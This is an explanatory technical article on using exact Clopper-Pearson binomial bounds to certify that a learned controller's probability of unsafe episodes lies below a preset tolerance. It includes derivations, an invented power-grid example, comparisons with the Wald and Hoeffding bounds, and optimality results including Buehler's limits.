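# Exact binomial certification of learned controllers: bounding the probability of unsafe operation from held-out simulation scenarios

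## What is tested: a fixed controller, random scenarios and an unsafe outcome

Exact binomial certification is a statistical method for deciding whether a machine-learned controller is safe enough to use. A controller is a program that reads the state of a physical system, such as a car, a ship or a power grid, and chooses what the system does next. A learned controller is usually a neural network, often trained by simulated trial and error (reinforcement learning). The tester freezes the controller, runs it through many randomly drawn simulated episodes not used in its training, and counts the episodes with an unsafe outcome. The tester then uses the count to compute an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe episode, and accepts the controller only if the bound is below a limit chosen beforehand. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published the bound in 1934.

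### Why testers treat the controller as a black box

The test does not require looking inside the controller. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) treats a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Learned controllers can meet either condition.

The model is often unknown for commercial reasons. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe vendors who deliver a trained controller as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer sends in an observation and gets back an action, but sees nothing else. Their example is a telephone network with equipment from several vendors, where learned controllers are expected to tilt antennas and set transmission power. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical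 Systems*, explain that shipbuilding suppliers also compile their models into machine code to protect their intellectual property, so engineers can simulate a whole ship but can't read the models of its parts.

Tools for proving properties of neural networks have become quite good. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, and one network in the competition has 138 million parameters. But the questions about large networks are mostly narrow, such as whether a slight change to one picture can alter its label. Proving a controller safe means accounting for every state the system might reach, including the physics, and the competition's problems of this kind are tiny. One concerns a network of 275 parameters, and another set covers nine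 control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of up to about 4,000 parameters. A single proof can take days. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that the tools can express only a limited range of properties, and that for reinforcement learning it is hard to build an abstraction of the environment that is both correct and useful.

A black-box test avoids all this because the number of episodes it needs does not depend on the size of the network. Unlike a proof, which covers every case, a test covers only a sample, so it can support only a statement about a probability.

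### An invented example: a small power grid

Suppose a utility wants a learned controller to run a small power grid. Every few minutes, the controller may switch lines in or out and charge or drain batteries. The utility and all its numbers are invented, but the application is real. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested such controllers in the Grid2Op simulator and found that plain reinforcement learning was brittle when lines failed.

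The utility runs the frozen controller on 1,000 simulated days, and 3 of them have an unsafe outcome. It will tolerate an unsafe outcome on at most 1% of days, and it wants at most a 5% chance of approving a controller that exceeds that limit.

For each day, the simulator draws a scenario, which consists of the starting state, the demand for power, the wind and sun, any line faults, and the seeds for any random numbers the controller uses. At each step until midnight, the controller picks an action based on the current state, and the grid equations give the next state. The scenario therefore fully determines the trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states. Corso and colleagues write the whole process as a single function from disturbances to a trajectory.

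### Turning a whole day into one yes or no

A trajectory holds thousands of numbers, but the test records only whether it was safe or unsafe. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A flight that breaks this rule for one second counts as unsafe, just like one that breaks it for an hour. Because the test ignores severity, a power utility that cares about the difference between a brief overload and a regional blackout has to test for them separately.

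A failure probability means little without its definition of failure, which can matter more than which controller is tested. GS and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run under a speed limit and tested it on 10,000 episodes. One version failed at its task in 1.5% of them but violated its safety limit in 99.8%. They count either kind of failure in their certificates. Changing the safety limit can also change the result greatly. In their tests, each episode accumulates a safety cost and is unsafe if the total exceeds a budget. For one controller steering a simulated robot to a goal, the average upper bound on the failure probability was 47.5% with a budget of 25, 3.3% with a budget of 100, and 1.1% with a budget of 1,000.

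The definition of an unsafe outcome also has to cover unfinished runs, which are easy to forget. A controller that stops early has less time in which to do anything wrong. On the public leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator, the score was the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, and participants found that they could score higher by halting partway. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on their own driving model in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. Without early stopping, the model covered 69% of the route and scored 0.96 out of 100. When they stopped it after about a kilometre, it covered 11% and scored 5.10, without driving any better. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. The same loophole can affect an estimate of failure probability. If "unsafe" means "the log shows a violation", a controller whose software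 crashes at 3 a.m. records no violations for the rest of the day.

The tester can count an unfinished run as unsafe, count it as safe if nothing had gone wrong yet, or throw it out. Throwing it out is the worst choice, because the count then covers only the days that finish, and a controller that tends to crash just before trouble looks safer than it is. Counting every unfinished run as unsafe can be too strict, since a car that pulls over safely has arguably done the right thing. For a power grid the strict rule seems right, so the utility marks a day unsafe if any line exceeds its limit, any customer loses supply, or the run ends before midnight for any reason.

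The tester has to define the unsafe outcome before seeing the results used for certification. For example, *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) first tried to certify that a simulated robot would, more often than not, reach its goal before incurring any safety cost, but the test did not support this. The paper then ran a 16-episode pilot and switched to a different event, in which the robot incurs no safety cost before its first goal or 500 steps, whichever comes first. This definition is looser, because a robot that wanders harmlessly until time runs out now passes instead of failing. The change is still legitimate because the paper disclosed it, fixed 256 new random seeds before the final evaluation, and left the earlier outcomes out of the calculation.

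### The unsafe-operation probability is an average

Write U(x) = 1 if scenario x ends unsafe and U(x) = 0 if it ends safe. The unsafe-operation probability p is the average of U over the stated distribution of scenarios:

p = E[U(X)] = P(U(X) = 1), where X is a scenario drawn from that distribution.

The probability p depends on the controller, the definition of "unsafe" and the distribution of scenarios. Suppose the grid controller fails on 0.1% of calm days and 5% of stormy ones. If a tenth of the days are stormy, p is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, which is well under the utility's limit. If three tenths are stormy, p rises to 1.57% and the same controller is unacceptable. A low average can also hide a high failure rate in some conditions, as in the first case, where the controller still fails on one stormy day in twenty.

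The failure probability p is a fixed number, but when the system is a black box, the tester can only approximate it by running episodes and counting failures. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) defines failure probability in the same way and makes the same point.

### Why the count is binomial

The number of unsafe days follows a binomial distribution, even if the controller has a billion parameters and the grid behaves chaotically. The argument has four steps.

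1. Freezing the controller fixes the function U. The same scenario always gets the same mark, since the scenario includes every random seed.
2. The tester draws n scenarios independently. Each mark depends on its own scenario and on nothing else, so the marks are independent too.
3. Each mark equals 1 with probability p. That is just the definition of p.
4. Any particular sequence of marks with k ones and n − k zeros therefore has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The number of such sequences is C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!), the number of ways to choose which k of the n days are the unsafe ones.

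Multiplying the two gives the binomial distribution with parameters n and p. With K for the number of unsafe runs before the test takes place,

P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For example, with five days and p = 10%, the probability of exactly one unsafe day is about 33%, because the unsafe day can be any of the five and each case has probability 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.0656. However complex the controller is, it affects this calculation only through p.

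Before the weather is drawn, every day has the same probability p of ending unsafe, because the draw is part of the trial. Once the weather is known, that probability differs between a stormy day and a calm one. If the tester instead fixed the mix by hand, say at exactly 900 calm days and 100 stormy ones, the number of unsafe days would follow a different distribution.

The scenarios must be held out from training. If training had used these same 1,000 days, the function U would depend on the draws used to test it, and a controller that had in effect memorised them could pass the test and then fail on a new day. The scenarios must also be independent, so GS and colleagues keep the trained controller fixed, reset the simulator to a fresh random state before every episode, and draw all noise anew. Days cut from one shared weather record would not be independent. If the simulator were inaccurate,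 p would describe a different grid from the real one.

The observed rate of unsafe days is only an estimate of p. Three unsafe days in 1,000 is a rate of 0.3%, but by the binomial formula the utility would see exactly three with probability 22% if p were 0.3% and 14% if p were 0.5%. It therefore needs a bound on p that allows for this chance variation.

### What confidence means

Suppose p is 0.5% and a hundred laboratories each repeat the utility's test with 1,000 fresh days. Most will see between one and nine unsafe days. The true p is fixed, but each laboratory computes an upper bound on it from its own count, so the bounds vary. A method has 95% confidence if, whatever the true p, at least 95% of such bounds in the long run are at or above p. Statisticians call this long-run frequency the method's coverage.

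Confidence is therefore a property of the procedure, not of any one result. Jerzy Neyman introduced the term in this sense in 1934. Any single bound is either at or above p or below it. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* stresses, the 95% refers only to how often the method succeeds over very many studies, and only if all its assumptions hold. Saying "there is a 95% probability that p is below this number" also requires an assumption about which values of p were plausible before the test.

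Even people with statistical training often misinterpret confidence intervals. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statisticians, in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. Misinterpretations were common in every group, and a frequent one was to treat a confidence interval as a range that contains the true value with the stated probability.

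### How much risk, and how much error

Two percentages govern the decision, and readers easily mix them up.

| Symbol | Meaning | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a new scenario ends unsafe | Unknown |
| n | Held-out scenarios run | 1,000 |
| k | Scenarios that ended unsafe | 3 |
| ε | Tolerance: the largest p the certifier will accept | 1% |
| δ | Error level: the largest permitted chance that the test errs in the dangerous direction | 5% |

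The tolerance ε is the highest probability of an unsafe day on the grid that the utility will accept. At 1%, the utility accepts up to one unsafe day in a hundred, or three to four a year, even if the test makes no mistake. The error level δ limits the probability that the test wrongly approves a controller. At 5%, a controller whose true p is above 1% has at most a one in twenty chance of being approved because of an unusually lucky set of simulated days. Confidence is 1 − δ, here 95%, but "95% confidence" does not mean that 95% of days are safe.

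The utility can tighten ε or δ without changing the other. If it cut δ to one in a million, it would still tolerate three or four unsafe days a year, but it would be almost certain that the rate was no worse. If it instead cut ε to 0.01% and left δ alone, the controller would have to be far safer, but the test would require no stronger evidence against a lucky pass. GS and colleagues chose 5% for ε and 10% for δ in their robot tests. They make the same distinction, in which the threshold is the risk a deployer will tolerate and the confidence level reflects the uncertainty from a finite sample. The right ε depends on how bad an unsafe day would be, and the right δ on how bad a wrong certificate would be. The test described here requires the utility to choose both before it sees how many days were unsafe.

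## How the exact upper bound is derived

A controller with a true failure probability of 0.5% could easily have produced the utility's 3 unsafe days in 1,000. One with a failure probability of 5% would average 50 unsafe days, so it would almost never produce so few. The exact upper bound is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing 3 or fewer unsafe days falls to a small, preset level.

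### Testing every candidate value of p

To test a candidate value of p, the utility assumes it is the true value and calculates the probability that 1,000 days would contain 3 or fewer unsafe days. If that probability is below the error level δ, the observed result would be surprisingly good under that candidate, so the utility rules it out. Otherwise, the utility keeps the candidate.

The test uses "3 or fewer" because a count of 0, 1 or 2 would have been even stronger evidence of a low p. With K for the number of unsafe runs, as before, the probability is a sum of binomial terms:

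P(K ≤ k; p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

| Candidate p | Probability of 3 or fewer unsafe days in 1,000 | At δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 64.7% | Survives |
| 0.5% | 26.4% | Survives |
| 0.7% | 8.1% | Survives |
| 0.8% | 4.2% | Ruled out |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | Ruled out |

The largest survivor is the value of p at which the probability equals 5%, and it lies at about 0.77%. In general, the exact upper bound U(k) is the solution of

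P(K ≤ k; p) = δ.

Statisticians call this procedure inverting a test, because it turns a rule for rejecting values of p into a range of values that the test does not reject. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, defines the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound by the same equation. Here the bound is below the utility's 1% limit, so the controller passes.

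### Why the equation has one solution

This procedure works only if the values of p that are not ruled out form an unbroken interval from 0 to U(k). That requires P(K ≤ k; p) to decrease as p increases.

Suppose each of the n scenarios is assigned a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and is marked unsafe if its number is below p. Each scenario is then unsafe with probability p. If p increases and the numbers stay the same, scenarios can change from safe to unsafe but not back. The number of unsafe scenarios therefore never falls, so the probability of seeing k or fewer cannot increase as p rises.

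Calculus gives the rate. When one differentiates the sum term by term, nearly everything cancels in pairs, which leaves

d/dp P(K ≤ k; p) = −n C(n − 1, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹.

For k < n this is negative at every p strictly between 0 and 1. The probability falls continuously from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, so it equals δ at exactly one value of p.

A computer can find the crossing by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing it. At 0.5% the probability is 26.4%, which is too high, and at 1% it is 1.0%, which is too low, so the bound lies between them. The midpoint, 0.75%, gives 5.8%, which is slightly too high. The next midpoint, 0.875%, gives 2.5%, so the bound is between 0.75% and 0.875%. Even starting from the whole range 0 to 1, twenty halvings locate the bound to within one part in a million.

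If every run was unsafe (k = n), the bound is 1, because n or fewer unsafe runs are certain for any p, so no candidate value is ruled out.

### The Beta formula

The random numbers from the previous argument also lead to a formula. At most k of the n numbers fall below p exactly when the (k + 1)th smallest of them is at least p. The (k + 1)th smallest of n such numbers follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Therefore

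U(k) = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k),

where the (1 − δ) quantile is the value that a draw from the distribution stays below with probability 1 − δ. For the grid, the parameters are 4 and 997. If someone draws 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, the fourth smallest has a 95% chance of being below 0.77%.

Most statistical software can compute this quantile, as can a spreadsheet with BETA.INV(0.95, 4, 997). However, many packages return a two-sided interval by default, which splits δ between a lower and an upper limit. For 3 unsafe days in 1,000, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.87%. This is a valid upper bound, but it is higher than necessary because the utility does not need a lower limit.

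### Proof that the bound keeps its promise

The bound has coverage of at least 1 − δ for every true p and every n. The proof is short.

1. Fix the true p. Call a count k misleading if the bound computed from it is too low, that is, if U(k) < p.
2. P(K ≤ k; p) equals δ when p is U(k), and it falls as p rises. So k is misleading exactly when P(K ≤ k; p) < δ at the true p.
3. P(K ≤ k; p) grows with k. If some count is misleading, every smaller count is misleading too. Let m be the largest misleading count. If there is none, the bound never fails.
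4. The bound therefore fails exactly when K ≤ m. The probability of that is P(K ≤ m; p), which is below δ by step 2.

The argument never assumes that n is large or that p is far from zero. It does need the count to be binomial.

In the example of the hundred laboratories, each tests a controller with a true p of 0.5%. A laboratory that sees no unsafe days gets a bound of 0.30%, one that sees a single unsafe day gets 0.47%, and one that sees two gets 0.63%. Only counts of 0 and 1 therefore give a bound below the true p. The probability of seeing 0 or 1 unsafe days is 4.0%, so about four of the hundred laboratories will report a bound that is too low.

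### What "exact" means

In this example the bound succeeds 96% of the time, although the stated confidence is 95%, so its coverage does not equal 1 − δ. The bound is called "exact" because it uses the exact binomial distribution instead of an approximation, as *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026), which deals with averages of more general bounded quantities, uses the word for a guarantee that holds at every sample size and not only in the limit.

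Instead of "exact", the MIT lecture notes *Confidence Intervals for the binomial parameter p* (2015) use "secure" for an interval whose coverage is never below the stated level and "precise" for one whose coverage always equals it. Clopper-Pearson intervals are secure. No ordinary binomial interval is precise, because n runs can give only n + 1 different counts and hence only n + 1 bounds. When the true p rises past one of these bounds, the count that produces it no longer gives an interval containing p, so the coverage drops abruptly.

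Coverage follows a sawtooth pattern as p increases. With 1,000 days and δ = 5%, it is 100% for any p up to 0.299%, because even a perfect record gives a bound that high. Just beyond that point, a perfect record gives a bound below p, and coverage drops to 95%. It then climbs, since perfect records become rarer as p grows, and reaches 99.1% at p = 0.47%. Just beyond that, a count of 1 also gives a bound below p, and coverage falls back to 95%. The next drops are at p = 0.63% and 0.77%, from peaks of 98.7% and 98.3%.

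*Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) correctly notes that one-sided limits have exactly the stated coverage only at a finite set of values of p, the true error rate, and exceed it everywhere else. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) states that the bound fails with probability exactly δ for any large enough true error rate, but this holds only at those values of p.

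Statisticians disagree about whether the extra coverage is worth having. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, prefer methods whose coverage is close to the stated level but may dip below it. One is the Jeffreys interval, which uses a Beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½. Its one-sided form gives the utility a bound of 0.70% instead of 0.77%. But if the true p is 0.71%, every laboratory with 3 or fewer unsafe days reports a Jeffreys bound that is too low. This happens 7.6% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows.

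That may be a fair trade for estimating an average across many surveys. It is harder to defend for certification, because the utility has one controller with one unknown p, and good average coverage doesn't help if coverage is too low at that p. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as too conservative for practical use, but makes an exception for cases where coverage must never fall below the stated level. Certification is such a case. Thulin adds that some regulators require exact intervals, and that the binomial distribution is unusual in that the analyst can often be sure it is the right model. Brown and colleagues note that only a randomised procedure, which adds a chance draw, can hold coverage at exactly the stated level.

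### No unsafe runs and the rule of three

If all n runs are safe, the sum has only one term and the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. Solving it gives

U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n).

For 1,000 safe days at δ = 5%, the upper bound is 0.299%. For 100 safe runs, it is 2.95%. This agrees with a table in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, which gives a lower limit of 0.9705 on the probability of success for 100 successes in 100 trials.

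There is a version simple enough for mental arithmetic. Write δ^(1/n) as e^(−ln(1/δ)/n). Since e⁻ˣ is never less than 1 − x,

U(0) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the bound is almost 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under this rule, an event that did not occur in n cases has a rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. The approximation is conservative because it is always larger than the exact bound. The difference matters with 10 runs, where the exact bound is 25.9% and the rule gives 30%, but it is negligible with 1,000 runs.

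The numerator is 3 only when δ = 5%. It rises to 4.6 at δ = 1% and to 13.8 at one in a million. Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial of a new treatment shows no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favors the exact formula in that case because it works for any error level.

After a test with no failures, people may also be tempted to switch from a planned two-sided interval to a one-sided upper bound, which uses all of δ for the upper limit instead of half. In the MIT notes' example of 20 trials at 99% confidence, the switch lowers the upper limit for zero failures from 23.3% to 20.6%, but coverage falls below 99% for some values of p, to as low as 98.7%. The utility avoids this problem by choosing a one-sided bound before the test.

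### Why the usual shortcuts do worse

Two simpler formulas are common, and the utility's data show what is wrong with each.

The Wald bound appears in most introductory textbooks. It replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve centred on the observed rate k/n, which statisticians write as p̂:

Wald bound = p̂ + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.645 for δ = 5%.

For 3 unsafe days in 1,000, the square root is 0.173% and the Wald bound is 0.58%. This is lower than the exact bound of 0.77%, but the Wald bound does not provide 95% confidence. Its margin depends on the observed rate, so a lucky run of safe days lowers both the estimate and the margin. With no unsafe days, both are zero and so is the bound, even if only one day was simulated.

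The error is large at the failure rates that matter for certification. If the true p is 0.59%, every laboratory with 3 or fewer unsafe days gets a Wald bound below p, and 16% of laboratories will have that few. If the true p is 0.27%, the bound is too low 25% of the time. This happens because the bell curve is symmetric, while the binomial distribution is lopsided when only a few unsafe days are expected.

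Running more scenarios doesn't reliably improve the coverage of the Wald interval. For p = 0.5%, Brown and colleagues computed that the coverage of the two-sided 95% interval climbs slowly to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The drop occurs because the interval computed from one failure just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials but falls just short with 592, and the probability of exactly one failure is about 15%. Brown and colleagues also found that the conditions eleven popular textbooks attach to the interval, such as requiring at least five expected failures, don't prevent such lapses in coverage.

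Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound with the opposite fault. It says that the chance of an observed rate at least t below the true p is no more than e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

Hoeffding bound = p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This bound is valid for every p and n, but for the utility it is 0.30% + 3.87% = 4.17%, more than five times the exact bound. The 3.87% margin depends only on n and δ. Even if all 1,000 days were safe, the bound would be 3.87%, so 1,000 days are too few to certify any controller to the utility's 1% limit with this bound.

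| Unsafe days in 1,000 | Exact | Wald | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0% | 3.87% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 0.58% | 4.17% |
| 30 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| 300 | 32.5% | 32.4% | 33.9% |

Hoeffding's margin has to cover the worst case, p = 50%, where the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe mark, p(1 − p), is 0.25. At p = 0.5% the variance is about fifty times smaller, so counts of rare failures vary far less than the inequality allows for.

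Langford derives the simple formula in two steps, each of which loses some precision. The first replaces the exact binomial probability with the Chernoff bound e^(−n·KL), where KL = p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) measures how far the observed rate p̂ is from p. The second replaces KL with the smaller quantity 2(p − p̂)². On the grid data, stopping after the first step gives a bound of 0.94%, so nearly all the loss comes from the second. The loss is modest when failures are common. For 38 errors in 100 and a total error level of 10%, Langford gets a two-sided interval of 26% to 50% from the simple formula and 30% to 47% from the exact calculation.

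Both shortcuts are common in statistical model checking, which estimates the probability that a system meets a formal requirement by simulating it many times. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field's software and found that many tools either used methods like Wald's, which are wrong more often than their stated error rate, or used Hoeffding's bound (there called the Okamoto bound) and needed far more simulations than necessary. The paper recommends Clopper-Pearson for a fixed number of runs.

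### Where the method comes from

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, wanted limits for a proportion that would be correct in a specified percentage of repeated samples. They supplied charts for reading off the limits or choosing a sample size, which were useful before computers because the equation for U(k) is laborious to solve by hand. According to the MIT notes, a table of binomial tail probabilities published in 1955 filled a book of more than 500 pages, even though it skipped most sample sizes above 500.

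The reasoning is the same as in Jerzy Neyman's general method for building confidence intervals, which he set out in full in 1937. For each possible p, the statistician chooses a set of outcomes with total probability at least 1 − δ. After the experiment, the statistician keeps every p whose set contains the actual outcome. To get an upper bound, the statistician leaves the lowest counts out of each set, which gives the same test of each candidate p that began the derivation. The word "fiducial" in the 1934 title comes from a rival theory by Ronald Fisher.

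Langford used the same calculation in machine learning to bound the future error rate of a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and called the result the test set bound. This bound is the largest error rate at which k or fewer mistakes still have probability at least δ, which is exactly U(k). Langford describes the procedure as a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples, and a verifier then draws the examples and computes the bound. A controller's developer corresponds to the learner, and its certifier to the verifier.

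At the time, many researchers reported the average test error plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford trained decision trees on a collection of public datasets and compared these intervals with the exact bound. Unlike the exact intervals, some of the conventional ones extended below 0 or above 1, and some had zero width because the classifier had made no test errors.

*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applied Clopper-Pearson calculations to neural-network controllers for a car that must climb out of a valley, a walking robot and a magnetic levitation system. The robot's network had layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for the proof tools of the time. At an error level of 1%, it took an average of 42 simulated walks to conclude that the robot had a probability above 88% of covering a set distance in five seconds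 without falling or veering off. For a longer distance, it took an average of 140 walks to reach the opposite conclusion.

Zarei and colleagues ran simulations in batches and stopped once the evidence looked strong enough, but the coverage proof here assumes that n is fixed in advance. Budde and colleagues warn that recomputing a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run, and stopping when it is narrow enough, invalidates the coverage guarantee.

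The calculation is still in regular use. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (2026) fits a model to part of the data from a control system, counts how often its predictions are badly wrong on the rest, and inverts the binomial to bound the probability of a bad prediction. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measure how often teams of AI agents succeed together, put a Clopper-Pearson interval around each measured frequency, and compute the lowest overall reliability that the intervals allow.

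Some recent work on certifying controllers instead uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible outcomes with a guaranteed probability of containing the next one. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that several of these papers contain a misreading of this guarantee. When the only outcomes are safe and unsafe, the method can reach its promised success rate by predicting "safe or unsafe" often enough, a prediction that is always correct but gives no information about p. They recommend binomial intervals such as Clopper-Pearson for bounding p.

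## Which valid upper bound is the tightest

Many upper bounds have at least 95% coverage, including a rule that always reports 100%. For 3 unsafe days in 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives 4.17% and the exact bound gives 0.77%. The utility can approve its controller only if the bound is below 1%, so it wants the smallest valid bound. Under mild conditions, the exact bound is the smallest at every possible count.

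### The theorem and its proof

Let B be any rule that turns the number of unsafe runs k into an upper bound B(k). Suppose it meets three conditions:

- It is valid. Whatever the true p, the bound is at least p with probability at least 1 − δ.
- It is monotone, which means that more unsafe runs never lead to a lower bound.
- It is not randomised, so the same count always gives the same bound.

Then B(k) ≥ U(k) for every k from 0 to n, where U(k) is the exact bound. U also meets all three conditions, so it gives the smallest bound of any such rule at every count.

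The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction.

1. Suppose a rival B is smaller than U at some count k. Pick a p between the two, so that B(k) < p < U(k).
2. B is monotone, so B(j) is also below p for every j smaller than k. If p is the true value, the rival misses it whenever K ≤ k.
3. P(K ≤ k; p) equals δ at p = U(k) and falls as p rises. At the smaller p chosen here, it is above δ. (For k = n it is 1.)
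4. The rival therefore misses p with probability above δ, so it is not valid.

For example, suppose a rival method gives an upper bound of 0.74% for 3 unsafe days in 1,000. If the true p is 0.75%, its bound is too low whenever there are 3 or fewer unsafe days, which happens 5.8% of the time. Raising its bounds for 4 or more unsafe days would not help, because the errors come from counts of 0 to 3. Raising its bounds for 0, 1 and 2 above 0.75% would fix the coverage, but then 0 unsafe days would get a higher bound than 3.

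The theorem implies that a certificate should round its bound up. The exact bound for the grid is 0.7736%, so a certificate with two decimals should print 0.78%. If a certifier printed 0.77% for this count and the true p were 0.771%, the printed bound would be too low 5.1% of the time.

Wang (2010), in *On construction of the smallest one-sided confidence interval*, credits this result for a single proportion to Bol'shev (1965) and, independently, to a 2006 paper by Wang.

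### Buehler's limits

The general idea goes back at least to 1957, when R. J. Buehler studied systems with two components that engineers test separately. If the system fails only when both components fail, its failure probability is the product of two unknown probabilities, and the data are two counts instead of one. Buehler's method has three steps.

1. Before the test, rank all possible results from most to least reassuring.
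2. After the test, consider each possible pair of component failure probabilities. Keep the pair if it gives a probability above δ to results at least as reassuring as the one observed.
3. Report the largest system failure probability among the pairs kept.

This gives the smallest valid limit that respects the chosen ranking. The proof is the same as above, with "K ≤ k" replaced by "a result at least as reassuring". When there is only one count, the natural ranking is by that count, so Buehler's limit equals the exact bound.

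Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example of how much Buehler's method can tighten a lower limit. A system works only if both of its parts work. One part passes all 6 of its tests, the other passes all 8, and the engineer wants a 90% lower confidence limit on the system's reliability. The simple approach multiplies the 95% lower limits for the two parts, 60.7% and 68.8%, to get 41.7%. Buehler's method gives 68.1%.

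With two counts, the bound depends on how the possible results are ranked. Wang computed lower limits for the difference between two success rates from 1 success in 4 trials for one treatment and 0 in 1 for the other. One ranking gave −0.756 and another gave −0.950. This problem doesn't arise with a single count because almost everyone would rank the results the same way.

Lloyd and Kabaila (2010) write in *Letter to the Editor* that Buehler's technique stayed virtually unknown outside the reliability field for over 40 years because Buehler had illustrated it with a reliability problem. They note that Wang had rediscovered the technique, and they direct readers to the literature on its properties.

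The exact bound's optimality also depends on every run having the same failure probability, which might not hold if the utility fixed the weather at exactly 900 calm days and 100 stormy ones. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (2022) notes that Clopper-Pearson bounds are not always valid for the average of unequal probabilities. They can fail when nearly every run is unsafe. For example, with two runs whose failure probabilities are 100% and 94.95%, a 95% upper bound falls below the average 5.05% of the time. When failures are rare, the bound remains valid for a fixed mix because misleadingly low failure counts are no more likely than under the binomial distribution. This follows from an inequality that *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) uses in testing medical AI.

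### Why the bound has to be monotone

The theorem is false without the monotone condition, which rules out bounds that fall when the controller fails more often. One counterexample is a rule that gives a bound of 0% if exactly 100 of the 1,000 days are unsafe, and 100% otherwise. Whatever the true p, the probability of exactly 100 unsafe days is at most 4.2%, so the rule is wrong at most 4.2% of the time and is a valid 95% upper bound. At k = 100, it is far below the exact bound of about 11.7%.

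Learned-Miller and Bissias (2025), in *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean*, give a less absurd example by swapping the two most favourable results in Buehler's ranking. In the utility's test, this means ranking one unsafe day ahead of none. The bound for one unsafe day then falls from 0.47% to 0.45%, while the bound for no unsafe days rises from 0.30% to 0.47%. Both rankings give valid bounds, but neither gives the smaller bound at every count. Learned-Miller and Bissias prove that for two or more runs, at any confidence level, no valid non-randomised bound is the best for every possible result. Kabaila and Lloyd (2000), in *When do best confidence limits exist?*, reached the same conclusion for discrete data under conditions they describe as commonly satisfied.

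Even without the monotone condition, any valid non-randomised rule based on the count that gives a lower bound than the exact one at some count must give a higher bound at another. This makes the exact bound admissible. Learned-Miller and Bissias prove that a Buehler bound is admissible if it gives a different value for every possible result. The exact bound meets this condition because U(k) rises with every additional failure.

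### Choosing the smallest of several bounds

Computing several valid bounds and reporting the lowest generally breaks the guarantee. Suppose the utility splits its 1,000 days into two batches of 500, computes an exact 95% bound from each, and reports the smaller one. The reported bound is too low if either batch's bound is too low, which can happen up to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time.

A rule like the one that reports 0% at exactly 100 unsafe days exists for every count from 100 to 900, and each is valid on its own. Someone who chose among them after the test could report a failure probability of 0% for a controller that failed on 500 days.

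Computing several upper bounds and reporting the smallest is harmless if the candidates include the exact bound and are all valid, monotone, non-randomised functions of the same count. By the theorem, the exact bound is then always the smallest, so computing the others doesn't change the reported bound. The utility can safely compute Hoeffding's 4.17% alongside the exact 0.77% and report the lower figure. It can't include the Wald bound of 0.58%, because that bound is not valid.

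Li uses similar reasoning for systems so complicated that a computer can only approximate Buehler's limit. Li's algorithm always returns a limit at least as conservative as Buehler's, so an engineer can run it several times and report the tightest result without losing coverage, provided every run uses the same ranking.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

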